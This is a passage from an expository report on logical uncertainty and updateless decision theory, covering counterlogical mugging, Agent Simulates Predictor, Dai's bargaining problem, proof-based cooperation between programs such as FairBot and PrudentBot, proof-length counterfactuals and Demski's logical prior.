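Omega might also cheat. It cannot choose the result of a fair coin toss, but it could look up pi and offer wagers only on digits it knows to be even. Nesov answers that Omega's decision to run the game does not depend on the digit. If an agent instead assigns probability s to Omega having rigged the choice, and considers either parity equally likely otherwise, then q = (1 − s)/2, and paying is still better unless s is above about 98%. The reader who raised this objection to Slepnev proposed that Omega toss a coin to decide whether to bet on odd or even. With that safeguard, he was willing to keep paying however obvious the digit became.

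Another commenter accepted the setup but thought the agent should probably refuse to pay. When an updateless agent sees how a coin has landed, it learns where it is among the possible worlds on its list, and the worlds where the coin landed the other way stay on the list. When it computes a digit and finds that it is even, it learns something about the list itself, that none of the worlds has an odd digit. This may change the value of every policy, and the commenter did not know how an agent should balance the later valuation against the earlier one. A different reader doubted that the two kinds of ignorance are so different, and imagined a fact about the world locked in a safe whose combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe would then feel exactly like not knowing the solution.

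Coins and digits do differ here, but the difference doesn't help Slepnev's author. The author can foresee that P will revalue its policies after computing the digit, and estimates that letting P act on the new values would cost $4,950. Making P's answer depend on the digit doesn't help either, because Omega asks for money only when the digit is even, so a program that pays only on odd digits would never pay. In many other problems, this kind of dependence would be a good way to use knowledge that P will have and its author lacks, since the author can refer to the digit in the code without computing it.

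Slepnev found it hard to accept that an agent should keep caring about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. His argument doesn't quite require this. An author who already knows that 2 + 2 = 4 gives any other answer a probability of 0, and so writes a program that refuses to bet on it. The same applies to Dai's wager on the number 0. One reply in the discussion suggested that a fact can serve as a logical coin only if it is harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. It is still odd that P must treat a fact as open because its author found it obscure. An author with a faster computer would have found the digit and written a program that refuses the bet. The two programs could later have the same mathematical knowledge and still act differently.

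### Agent Simulates Predictor

In counterlogical mugging, the agent that pays is poorer in the only logically possible world. In 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a problem in which an agent loses real money by using a logical fact it has worked out. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and which *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates. The agent may take the first of two boxes or both. The second box holds $1,000. A highly accurate predictor has put $1,000,000 in the first box if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the second. An agent that takes both boxes will most likely find the first one empty, which is a reason to take only the first. But the predictor has already filled the first box or left it empty, and in either case taking both yields $1,000 more.

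In Drescher's version, Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, but it can reason about how the agent works. The agent runs the predictor's program to learn the prediction, then treats the contents of the first box as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without following the agent's calculations in detail, so it leaves the first box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that chose not to work out the prediction, and predictably took only the first box, would get $1,000,000.

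*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) makes this precise with agents and predictors that search for proofs. One side uses Peano arithmetic, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The predictor fills the first box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

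Given the stronger axioms and a limit on the length of its proofs, the agent can prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor proves that it does. From this it derives that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It can't prove that any action yields more, so it takes one box, and the predictor proves that it does and fills the box.

When the agent and predictor swap axioms and limits, the agent can reproduce the predictor's whole search and determine whether the first box is full. If it is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can prove this, so it leaves the first box empty.

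A commenter on the post notes that in this second case the agent's axioms do not imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still worries that the agent proves that taking one box would yield $0, and never that it would yield $1,000,000.

Dai's suggestion that an agent might be a copy inside a prediction does not help here, because Drescher's predictor is too weak to simulate the agent in full. An agent that has run the predictor's entire program can conclude that it is real. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) develops an idea similar to Dai's for the ordinary Newcomb's problem. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or the predictor's simulation values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000), even if it counts only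 what its act causes.

Some readers think Drescher's problem is unfair. A predictor that paid only agents that choose the first option in alphabetical order would also be unfair, and would give no reason to revise decision theory. By a common standard, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent decides and not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem meets this standard, but *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* suggests that Drescher's may not, since the predictor can predict only agents whose algorithms are simple enough. However, bargaining has the same structure, so a standard that excluded Drescher's problem would also exclude a good deal of ordinary negotiation. Suppose two players each write down a claim on $10 and get nothing if the claims add up to more than $10. A human who knows that the opponent can simulate him and will make the best reply to his claim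 can claim $9 and leave the opponent $1.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that ending up poorer makes an agent irrational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Most people who take both leave with $1,000, and almost all who take one leave with $1,000,000, yet Schwarz holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. An agent that has computed the prediction is in the same position as someone who can see what the boxes contain. For Schwarz, Drescher's problem shows at most that a rational agent can be unlucky in which predictor it faces. Someone designing an agent to face such predictors would still build one that takes a single box.

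In the simplest such design, the agent decides early, using a small enough part of its computing power for the predictor to follow. That solves this one problem, but a general method would need a rule for when the agent should stop thinking. The agent could instead decide from a logical prior in which the prediction is uncertain. That prior would still have to include the logical link between the agent's policy and the prediction, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to expect $1,000,000 from taking one box.

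## From 2012: cooperation between agents who know different logical facts

An agent that faces Omega only has to settle what its own prior contains, but an agent that makes a deal with another agent also depends on the other's prior. This is because an exchange that looks attractive to an agent that has not computed a digit of pi can look like a loss to one that has. Wei Dai described this problem in a short 2012 LessWrong post, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*.

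Dai imagines two agents, one that cares only about the number of paperclips and one that cares only about the number of staples. Omega tells the paperclip maker that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Because it is odd, Omega has made a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples, and has given the paperclip maker control of it. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that can produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and given the staple maker control of it. The paperclip maker computes the digit and confirms that it is odd.

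| Digit | Agent in control | Result if it keeps control | Result if it hands control over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maker | 10^10 paperclips | 10^20 staples |
| Even | Staple maker | 10^10 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

The staple maker now asks for control of the universe. It argues that before they knew the digit, both agents would have agreed that whichever of them got control would hand it to the other. For a paperclip maker with a credence of 1/2 in each outcome, that agreement gives an expected 0.5 × 10^20 = 5 × 10^19 paperclips, while keeping control gives 0.5 × 10^10 = 5 × 10^9. The calculation is the same for the staple maker, with staples in place of paperclips.

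Once the paperclip maker knows that the digit is odd, it would lose 10^10 paperclips by handing over control and gain none, since no universe exists that could produce 10^20 paperclips. If the digit had been even, the staple maker would have had the same reason to refuse. Knowing the digit therefore prevents a deal that both agents would have valued enormously if they hadn't known it. Similarly, two farmers might happily agree in spring to share their harvests, but not in autumn, after one field has flooded. The farmers can sign a contract in spring, whereas Dai's agents made no agreement before they learned the digit.

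Dai saw a problem with either answer. If the staple maker is right, agents should keep agreements they never made but would have made if they had known less logic, and it is unclear how much less. Dai asked what deal the paperclip maker would have made without knowing that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staple maker is wrong, there is still the question of whether the two agents should also have refused before they knew the digit, when the exchange was plainly good for both.

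Dai gives a more practical case in which two people negotiate the goals of an AI system they are building together. They don't know how capable the system will be or how efficiently it will serve each person's goals, and he treats these as logical facts they have not worked out. They could agree now on a weighted average of their goals, though the weights will probably look wrong once they know more. They could instead give the system both sets of goals and let it set the weights later by a formal bargaining rule. Or they could follow the staple maker's reasoning and bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

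The timing of the agreement can double what each person expects to get. Suppose one person wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and their system will control whichever universe the digit determines. If they tell it to maximise the total number of paperclips and staples, it will make staples if the digit is odd and paperclips if it is even, which amounts to the exchange. Each person then expects 5 × 10^19 of what they want. If the system instead computes the digit first and then applies Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two people's gains, it will divide the raw materials equally, and each person can expect only about 2.5 × 10^19. Agreeing early leaves one person with nothing, however, and it depends on choosing suitable weights. If the system turned out to be better at making staples whatever the digit was, the person who wants paperclips would get none.

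One reader thought that a person with conflicting values faces the same choice, and might do better to learn more of the logical facts before merging those values into one set of priorities.

### Deciding from what the agents know now

Vladimir Nesov proposed in the comments that agents should set aside only the knowledge they do not share. He explained why older methods fall short. An agent could coordinate with its counterparts in other possible worlds by committing in advance, but it may not exist early enough to do so, and it would have to plan for every detail of what might happen. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory lets copies of an agent with the same knowledge decide together, but only in worlds that the agent's observations have not yet ruled out. It therefore does not cover counterfactual mugging, where the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails are in worlds that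 exclude each other.

Under Nesov's rule, these agents can still decide together. Each sets aside whatever it knows that the others do not. They all use the remaining knowledge to calculate the same joint strategy, which specifies what each should do given its own further information. Each then uses the information it set aside to follow the strategy. In counterfactual mugging, the two agents differ only in how they saw the coin land. When they set this aside, the best joint strategy is to pay. The agents need to share the remaining knowledge when they decide, but they need not have shared an earlier state of ignorance.

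In Dai's problem, both agents can compute the digit, so neither ignores it. They calculate their joint strategy knowing that the digit is odd, so they consider only the universe with 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. The staple maker has nothing to offer there, and the paperclip maker keeps everything. Nesov had argued in 2009 that an agent should pay Omega in a wager on a digit of pi, but now said he would keep the money if every agent involved could compute the digit. His rule also answers Dai's question about 1 + 1 = 2, because everyone knows it and so no agent has to treat it as uncertain.

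Dai replied with a version in which Omega explains the setup before the paperclip maker can compute the digit, and offers to replace the paperclip maker with an agent that will later hand over control. The paperclip maker would then expect to gain enormously by accepting, and Dai asked what reason it could have to refuse. If it should accept, an agent that follows Nesov's rule is not reflectively stable, for the same reason as in Slepnev's argument about an author writing a program.

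Nesov answered that he was now confused and no longer knew how to decide such cases. He described the problem from the position of a player who does not know whether it will win control or lose. The winner can either give the loser 10^20 of what the loser wants or keep 10^10 of what it wants itself. With even odds of winning, the player's expected results are as follows.

| | The other would hand over control | The other would keep control |
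|---|---|---|
| Would hand over control | 5 × 10^19 | 0 |
| Would keep control | 5 × 10^19 + 5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^9 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Players who know the digit are no longer in this game. The winner chooses between 10^10 and nothing, and the loser gets nothing and cannot bargain for more. Nesov was troubled that learning a fact should make the prospects worse whatever the fact turned out to be. He noted that this resembles Agent Simulates Predictor, in which an agent also loses by using too much information.

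He later returned to his first answer. He argued that the loser can get the 10^20 only as a gift from the winner, and that only a winner that does not know it has won has any reason to give it. Computing the digit strengthens the winner and weakens the loser, so the loser's prize shrinks. He then added to the same comment that he had changed his mind again. The argument explains why an informed winner keeps control, but not why an agent that does not yet know whether it will win should accept the worse prospect.

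Nesov also considered whether four agents should coordinate instead of two: the actual winner and loser, and the pair that would have existed if the digit had been even. The second pair would know that they were impossible, but he thought they could still reason. He compared them to the theory that adds to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This axiom is false, but the theory is consistent, and one can prove theorems in it. The four agents do not share the value of the digit, so they set it aside, and their joint strategy is to exchange control.

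Nesov's rule therefore gives opposite answers depending on whether the impossible pair is counted, and it doesn't specify whether to count them. Someone who also counted agents for whom 1 + 1 = 3 would have to set aside 1 + 1 = 2. Answering Dai's question of how much ignorance to pretend now requires deciding which impossible agents to count.

Another participant suggested looking for the first moment when anyone could bind the agent. For an artificial agent, that is when its programmer writes it. If the programmer is unsure about the millionth digit, the agent may treat it as uncertain too. This gives each agent a definite prior, but agents with different programmers can have different priors.

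### A deal between mismatched priors

An example invented for this report shows the effect such a difference can have. Ada and Ben are updateless agents who can make a deal about a digit of pi. If the digit is even, Ada can pay $100 to give Ben $10,000. If it is odd, Ben can pay $100 to give Ada $10,000. Ada's programmer could not compute the digit, so her prior gives each parity a probability of 1/2. The table shows what each combination of policies is worth to her.

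| Policies | Odd: Ben can pay | Even: Ada can pay | Ada's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Ada pays, Ben refuses | $0 | −$100 | −$50 |
| Ada refuses, Ben pays | +$10,000 | $0 | +$5,000 |
| Both refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If Ben's prior also leaves the digit at 50/50, his table mirrors hers. Each can then adopt the policy of paying if the other would, and each expects $4,950.

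Now suppose Ben's programmer had a faster computer and put the digit's parity into Ben's prior. Ada knows this but does not know the parity. If the digit is odd, paying is a certain loss of $100 under Ben's prior, so he refuses. Ada therefore has no chance of getting the $10,000 but still has a 50% chance of losing $100. Her expected value from paying falls from +$4,950 to −$50, so she refuses as well.

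This loses Ben $10,000 if the digit is even. He may tell Ada that he would have paid if the digit were odd, and he expects to lose nothing by promising this, because his prior gives an odd digit zero probability. But Ada has no reason to rely on the promise, because if the digit had been odd, Ben's programmer would have computed it just as easily and Ben's prior would have contained that digit instead.

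For the deal to succeed, both priors have to leave the digit open, but they don't have to assign the same probabilities. As in counterlogical mugging, an agent gains if its prior gives the case in which it receives the money a probability above about 1%, so the deal still works if Ada is 95% sure that the digit is even and Ben is 95% sure that it is odd. In Dai's problem, the threshold is about one in ten billion, so a paperclip maker that was almost certain the digit was odd should still agree to the exchange. If the priors contain the digit, one agent gives zero probability to the case in which it receives the reward, so no finite reward can make the deal worthwhile for that agent.

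Each agent also needs some reason to think the other's prior leaves the digit open. If Ada assigns this probability s, paying is worth 0.5 × s × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000s − 50 dollars to her, and she should pay if s is above 1%. If each could give the other only $150, s would have to be above two thirds. Ada can therefore tolerate a lot of doubt about Ben when the gains are very large, but not when they are modest.

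Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study games in which each player submits a program that receives some information about the other's program. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing the information the other receives, the programs can sustain only outcomes that were already stable in the original game. Suppose Ben's programmer could add the digit to his prior without Ada noticing. Ben would then avoid paying on an odd digit and still receive her money on an even one. Ada's programmer could do the same to Ben, so neither could rely on the deal.

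Ada and Ben can trade only over digits that both their priors leave open. If Ada's prior contains the first thousand digits of pi and Ben's contains the first million, they can make deals only about digits beyond the millionth. The agent with more logical facts in its prior sets the limit, even though the other would trade over more digits. Ben's programmer might hope to commit him to refusing first and leave Ada to adapt, which is how commitment races begin.

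### Why game theory usually assumes the mismatch away

Game theorists usually assume that players have a common prior, meaning that they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since. John Harsanyi introduced this assumption in the 1960s for games in which the players have different information. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

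Suppose Ada and Ben start from the same prior, and it is common knowledge that Ada gives rain a probability of 0.7 and Ben gives it 0.4. Let M be the set of possible worlds that fit everything that is common knowledge between them. Ada's private information divides M into parts, one for each thing she might have learned. Her probability for rain is 0.7 in every part, because that figure is common knowledge, so the prior probability of rain given M is also 0.7. The same argument with Ben's information gives 0.4. But the shared prior gives rain only one probability given M, so Ada's and Ben's probabilities cannot differ.

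Aumann's theorem assumes logical omniscience because it models knowledge with possible worlds. Each world is a consistent way for everything to be, and people know whatever is true in every world that their information leaves open. Every theorem of arithmetic is true in all of the worlds, so everyone knows every theorem and knows that everyone else does. If the millionth digit of pi is odd, Ada and Ben are both certain of it before they talk. Aumann's theorem is correct about digits of pi, but it doesn't cover the case where only one of two people has done the calculation.

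One could add worlds in which the digit has the wrong parity, much as Garber did for entailments. Aumann's proof still works if Ada and Ben have the same prior over the larger set of worlds and update by eliminating some of them. But the common prior is hard to justify. Its usual defense is that two rational people with the same information have no reason to hold different beliefs, so any difference between them must come from information. To extend this to logic, one would have to describe what a person believes before having any logical information. But Ada and Ben need some logical facts even to compare policies, and the usual defense does not determine which.

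Ada and Ben's deal would still fail even if they fully agreed about the digit. Ben can show Ada his calculation, and both will then be certain of the result. Sharing evidence often ends ordinary disagreements, but it doesn't end this one, because updateless agents choose their policies by their priors rather than their current beliefs, and the calculation changes neither prior.

### Programs that cooperate when they find a proof

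Dai's exchange also requires each agent to know what the other would do. One reader of his post would hand over control only if they were sure that the staple maker would have done the same. The reader added that no human could assure them of this, since there was no way to know that a human used the same method of deciding. Programs can give each other better evidence because they can read each other's source code.

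*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that try to prove how their opponents will act. Suppose two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Earlier researchers had designed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two such programs cooperate, but they defect if one has an extra comment in its code or is written in a different programming language.

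Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot instead cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. What two FairBots do against each other is less obvious. Each seems to wait for proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both to find no proof and defect.

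Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft that the two FairBots cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. □A means "Peano arithmetic proves A", which is itself a statement of arithmetic because numbers can represent proofs.

1. If there is a proof of A, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □A implies B. In the same way, □B implies A. Peano arithmetic can prove both facts from the programs' code.
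2. Any proof of "A and B" also provides a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
3. Combining these, Peano arithmetic proves that □(A and B) implies "A and B".
4. Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves "□P implies P" for some statement P, it also proves P. With "A and B" as P, it follows that Peano arithmetic proves that both programs cooperate.
5. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

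By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "□P implies P" only if it can already prove P. This is surprising because anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic accepts that whatever it proves is true, and so accepts the implication for every P. The theorem's proof uses a self-referential statement Q, constructed so that Peano arithmetic proves Q equivalent to "□Q implies P".

1. Suppose Q has a proof. Then "□Q implies P" has one too, since it is equivalent to Q. Peano arithmetic can also check the proof of Q, so □Q has a proof. These two proofs together give a proof of P. Hence □Q implies □P.
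2. By assumption, □P implies P. Hence □Q implies P.
3. The last statement is equivalent to Q, so Peano arithmetic has now proved Q.
4. Since Q has a proof, Peano arithmetic proves □Q, and step 2 then gives P.

No similar argument leads two FairBots to defect, because FairBot does not act on a proof that its opponent defects. Such a proof does trigger defection in CUPOD, a program that *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines to cooperate unless it finds one. Duclaux and colleagues list mutual defection as the outcome when CUPOD plays a copy of itself with a large enough limit on proof length, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than FairBot.

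FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and get 3 points instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by requiring a second proof, that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It looks for this proof in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The extra axiom is needed because FairBot defects against a program that always defects only after finding no proof that the program cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so to show that no such proof exists, Peano arithmetic would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

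FairBot's method does not carry over directly to Dai's exchange. The paperclip maker needs to know what the staple maker would do if the digit were even. But the digit is odd, and in standard logic a false statement implies every statement. Anyone who can prove that the digit is odd can therefore prove "if the digit is even, the staple maker hands over control", even about a staple maker that would never do so. As with Omega's prediction, it is more useful to ask what the staple maker's program does when told that the digit is even, though a program that checks the digit for itself may reject the message.

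Barasz and colleagues also warn that their method does not show how to choose among several mutually beneficial outcomes. In more complicated games, players using the natural versions of FairBot face a new bargaining problem, so the two people building an AI system in Dai's example would still have to agree on weights.

### Different axioms and different limits on proof length

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they can't prove the same theorems. Barasz and colleagues note that it is enough for their proof systems to share a weaker system in which the argument from Löb's theorem works, provided the weaker system can prove that both proof systems contain all its theorems. For example, one FairBot may use Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the other may use Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that it is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other,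 but the FairBots still cooperate because the argument needs only Peano arithmetic, which both systems include.

FairBots need enough logical facts in common, and extra knowledge does no harm because adding axioms never removes a proof. But adding a fact to a prior removes a possibility, so Ada and Ben need a logical fact that both their priors leave open.

A program with a false axiom can cooperate with FairBot and still be exploited by other opponents. Suppose an opponent cooperates only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this opponent always defects. But a FairBot with the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent can use that axiom to prove that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets nothing.

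The FairBots in these arguments can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studies versions that stop after checking all proofs of up to k characters. His theorem replaces "provable" in Löb's theorem with "provable in at most f(k) characters", where f(k) grows sufficiently faster than log k. The logarithm appears because a proof about a program with limit k has to include the number k, which takes about log k characters to write. If the proof system proves, for every k, that a statement p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Two copies of FairBot with the same limit therefore cooperate if the limit is large enough. Critch reports that when he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists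 what the two programs would do, all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

Critch also shows that the limits can differ. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Its limit includes an allowance that increases with the length of the opponent's code, since proofs about longer programs tend to be longer. For any two such programs, there is a threshold r such that they cooperate whenever both limits exceed r. One program could have a limit of a billion characters and the other a trillion, as long as r is below a billion. If one FairBot's limit is too small to find a proof, it defects. The other FairBot cannot prove the false statement that the first will cooperate, so it defects too.

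Other programs can lose more from a small limit. Critch, Dennis and Russell consider CUPOD against a program that always defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cannot write out even the simple proof that its opponent defects, so it cooperates and gets nothing. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Critch's theorem covers programs that have the same axioms but different limits on proof length, and Barasz and colleagues' remark covers programs that have different axioms and no limit on proof length. Neither result, as stated, covers programs with different axioms and finite limits. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to have finite versions, but in 2022 Critch and colleagues were less sure that existing results in logic were enough to prove this for every program of this kind.

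An AI model found a gap in Critch's published proof while checking a list of open problems, according to *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions in July 2026, and researchers have proved a version of the theorem with computer-checked steps, though in a proof system made for the purpose. The survey still lists the required size of the limits as an open problem. Nobody has given an explicit threshold for two FairBots in a specified standard system, so it isn't known whether the argument applies at limits that a real computer could search.

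### Pairings that remain unproved

Levine's survey, dated September 2026, also states that the outcomes of some pairings are conjectured but unproved. It refers to the open problems in Critch, Dennis and Russell's paper without naming the pairings. One of those problems was what FairBot and CUPOD do against each other when they have the same limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues have solved it for their own proof system.

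They note that exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD. Their axioms state that the symbols for the two actions stand for the numbers 0 and 1 but don't specify which is which, so the same exchange turns any proof about cooperation into an equally long proof about defection. FairBot and CUPOD therefore always take opposite actions against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. The argument depends on leaving one logical fact out of the axioms, and would not automatically work in a system that specified which action was 0.

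Duclaux and colleagues leave FairBot's games against several other programs undecided, including DBot and EBot. The clearest case is CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD and cooperates if the search fails. The search always fails against FairBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But FairBot cooperates in return only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates. This requires a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails.

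Such short proofs do not always exist. For example, a program might cooperate if it finds a proof of at most k characters that it defects against itself, and defect otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So no proof of at most k characters can show that the program defects, and because it finds none, it defects.

Nobody knows whether the proof that FairBot needs about CupodTrollBot is short enough. If it is, a standard system could prove in about n symbols that it contains no contradiction of length n or less, and whether any such system can do this is an open problem in logic. Duclaux and colleagues therefore leave open whether both programs cooperate or FairBot defects against a program that cooperates with it. The difficulty comes from giving both programs the same limit on proof length. For any fixed k, a check of every proof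 of up to k characters can be written out as a longer proof, so a FairBot with a sufficiently larger limit than CupodTrollBot's would find the proof it needs and cooperate.

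## 2012 and 2013: stored theorems, proof length and the first logical priors

Proof length also matters in counterlogical mugging. If the millionth digit is odd, Omega has to work out whether the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Since a false statement implies everything, Omega can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses".

In the 2012 discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, contributors proposed that Omega accept whichever conclusion has the shorter proof, that the agent pays or that it refuses. Programs that searched for proofs about their own actions already used this rule. Suppose the agent's code tells it to pay whenever Omega asks, and Omega can prove this in 40 lines. To prove that the agent refuses, Omega has to compute the digit, which takes 1,000 lines, and then derive the refusal from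 the contradiction with "the digit is even", since a contradiction implies anything. Omega therefore accepts the 40-line proof and pays the $10,000.

Two conflicting answers can't both have very short proofs if the digit is hard to compute. A proof that the agent pays on an even digit and a proof that it refuses on an even digit together show that the digit is not even. If any proof of that takes at least 1,000 lines, the two proofs together must be roughly that long or longer.

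This protection disappears when the digit's parity is easy to prove. Suppose Omega can prove in 20 lines that the digit is odd. It can then derive either answer from the contradiction in about 30 lines, so the 40-line proof from the agent's code no longer matters. One commenter asked why an agent should be penalised because somebody chose an easy digit. Allowing only hard-to-prove facts as logical coins would avoid the problem, but how hard a fact is to prove depends on which theorems one may cite without proving them again.

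### What a stored theorem does to the ranking

Another commenter suggested looking at what happens when one adds theorems as axioms, so that using them adds nothing to a proof's length. Different agents, or one agent in different situations, would then have different ideas about which facts depend on which.

Here is an example with invented proof lengths. The millionth digit of pi is odd, and an agent checks it with a program that uses a different formula from Omega's. The agent pays only if its program prints an odd digit. Since both formulas give the same digits, the agent would presumably refuse to pay if the digit were even. Running the agent's program takes 200 lines of proof, proving that the two formulas agree takes 500, and computing the digit by Omega's formula takes 1,000. Once Omega knows what the program prints, it needs 5 more lines to derive the agent's response from the agent's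 code.

| Statement | Shortest proof without the lemma | Shortest proof with the lemma stored |
|---|---|---|
| If the digit is even, the agent pays | 205 lines | 205 lines |
| If the digit is even, the agent refuses | 505 lines | 5 lines |

The lemma is the theorem that the two formulas agree. Without it, Omega's quickest way to prove that the agent pays is to run the agent's program and see that it prints an odd digit. This proof never uses the assumption that the digit is even, so Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would never have handed over $100. With the lemma in its database, Omega immediately infers that the agent's program would also have printed an even digit, and it keeps the money.

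Storing more theorems does not always improve the answer. If Omega stores the digit instead of the lemma, it can immediately contradict "the digit is even". Both statements then have proofs of about 10 lines, so comparing their lengths reveals nothing about the agent. Two reasoners with the same axioms can therefore disagree about what would have happened because they have proved different theorems, even if neither has made a mistake.

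### A short proof of the wrong consequence

Scott Garrabrant later conjectured that a statement is a genuine consequence of a false assumption if the proof from the assumption is short enough. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which this fails. The agent's first action pays $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing otherwise, and its second action pays $5. It takes the first action only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields $10.

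1. Suppose there is such a proof. The agent then takes the first action, and Peano arithmetic can verify this. It therefore proves that the agent gets $10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
2. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Assuming it is consistent, the proof does not exist, and the agent takes the second action and gets $5.
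3. Peano arithmetic can reproduce this reasoning. From "the agent takes the first action" it derives that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and so that the agent gets nothing.

So there is a fairly short proof that the first action would have yielded nothing, and no proof that it would have yielded $10. But Peano arithmetic is consistent, as far as anyone can tell, and $10 is the sensible answer.

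*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed repairing the idea by adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom and comparing the shortest proof of a conclusion with the shortest proof of its negation. The proof that the agent gets $10 then takes only a few lines, while the proof that it gets nothing still has to go through Gödel's theorem. The post also noted that the comparison handles early set theory badly. Russell's paradox gives a contradiction there in a few lines, but mathematicians reasoned sensibly in the theory until they noticed it. An update at the top of the post reports that the revised conjecture is false too.

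### Drawing theories at random

Proof length can rank the consequences of a false statement, but it doesn't give the statement itself a probability, as a logical prior does. Abram Demski had been working on such a prior since at least 2009, when he asked on a mailing list how to restate the Solomonoff distribution in terms of logic (Demski 2009). The Solomonoff distribution is a prior over sequences of bits, obtained by feeding random input to a general-purpose computer. It favours sequences that short programs can produce. A list of true and false sentences can be encoded as a string of bits, but the distribution doesn't account for the logical connections between the sentences.

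Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) builds those connections in by generating whole theories.

1. Draw a sentence of first-order logic at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Discard it if it contradicts the sentences accepted so far. Otherwise accept it.
3. Repeat forever.

The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually accepts it. A provable sentence never contradicts anything the process has already accepted, so the process accepts it with probability 1. Demski proves that the resulting probabilities are coherent, so anyone who updates this prior on the axioms of arithmetic is immediately certain of every digit of pi.

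No computer can carry out the second step exactly, because no program can decide in general whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski therefore approximates it with a program that generates a theory as above, but searches for contradictions only for a time t after adding each sentence. If it finds one, it removes the latest sentence and continues. Once it has accepted the sentence in question or its negation, it adds one to the count of "yes" or "no", raises t, and starts again. The share of "yes" results converges to the true prior probability.

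Suppose the accepted sentences include the axioms of arithmetic and the question is whether the millionth digit is even. "The digit is even" and "the digit is odd" are about the same length, so the program is about equally likely to draw either one first. While t is too short for the program to compute the digit, it keeps whichever sentence it drew first, and the estimate stays near 1/2. When t is long enough, the program always rejects the false sentence, and the estimate moves to 0 or 1. As Demski notes, the approximation treats a theorem whose proof can't be found within t exactly like a sentence with no proof.

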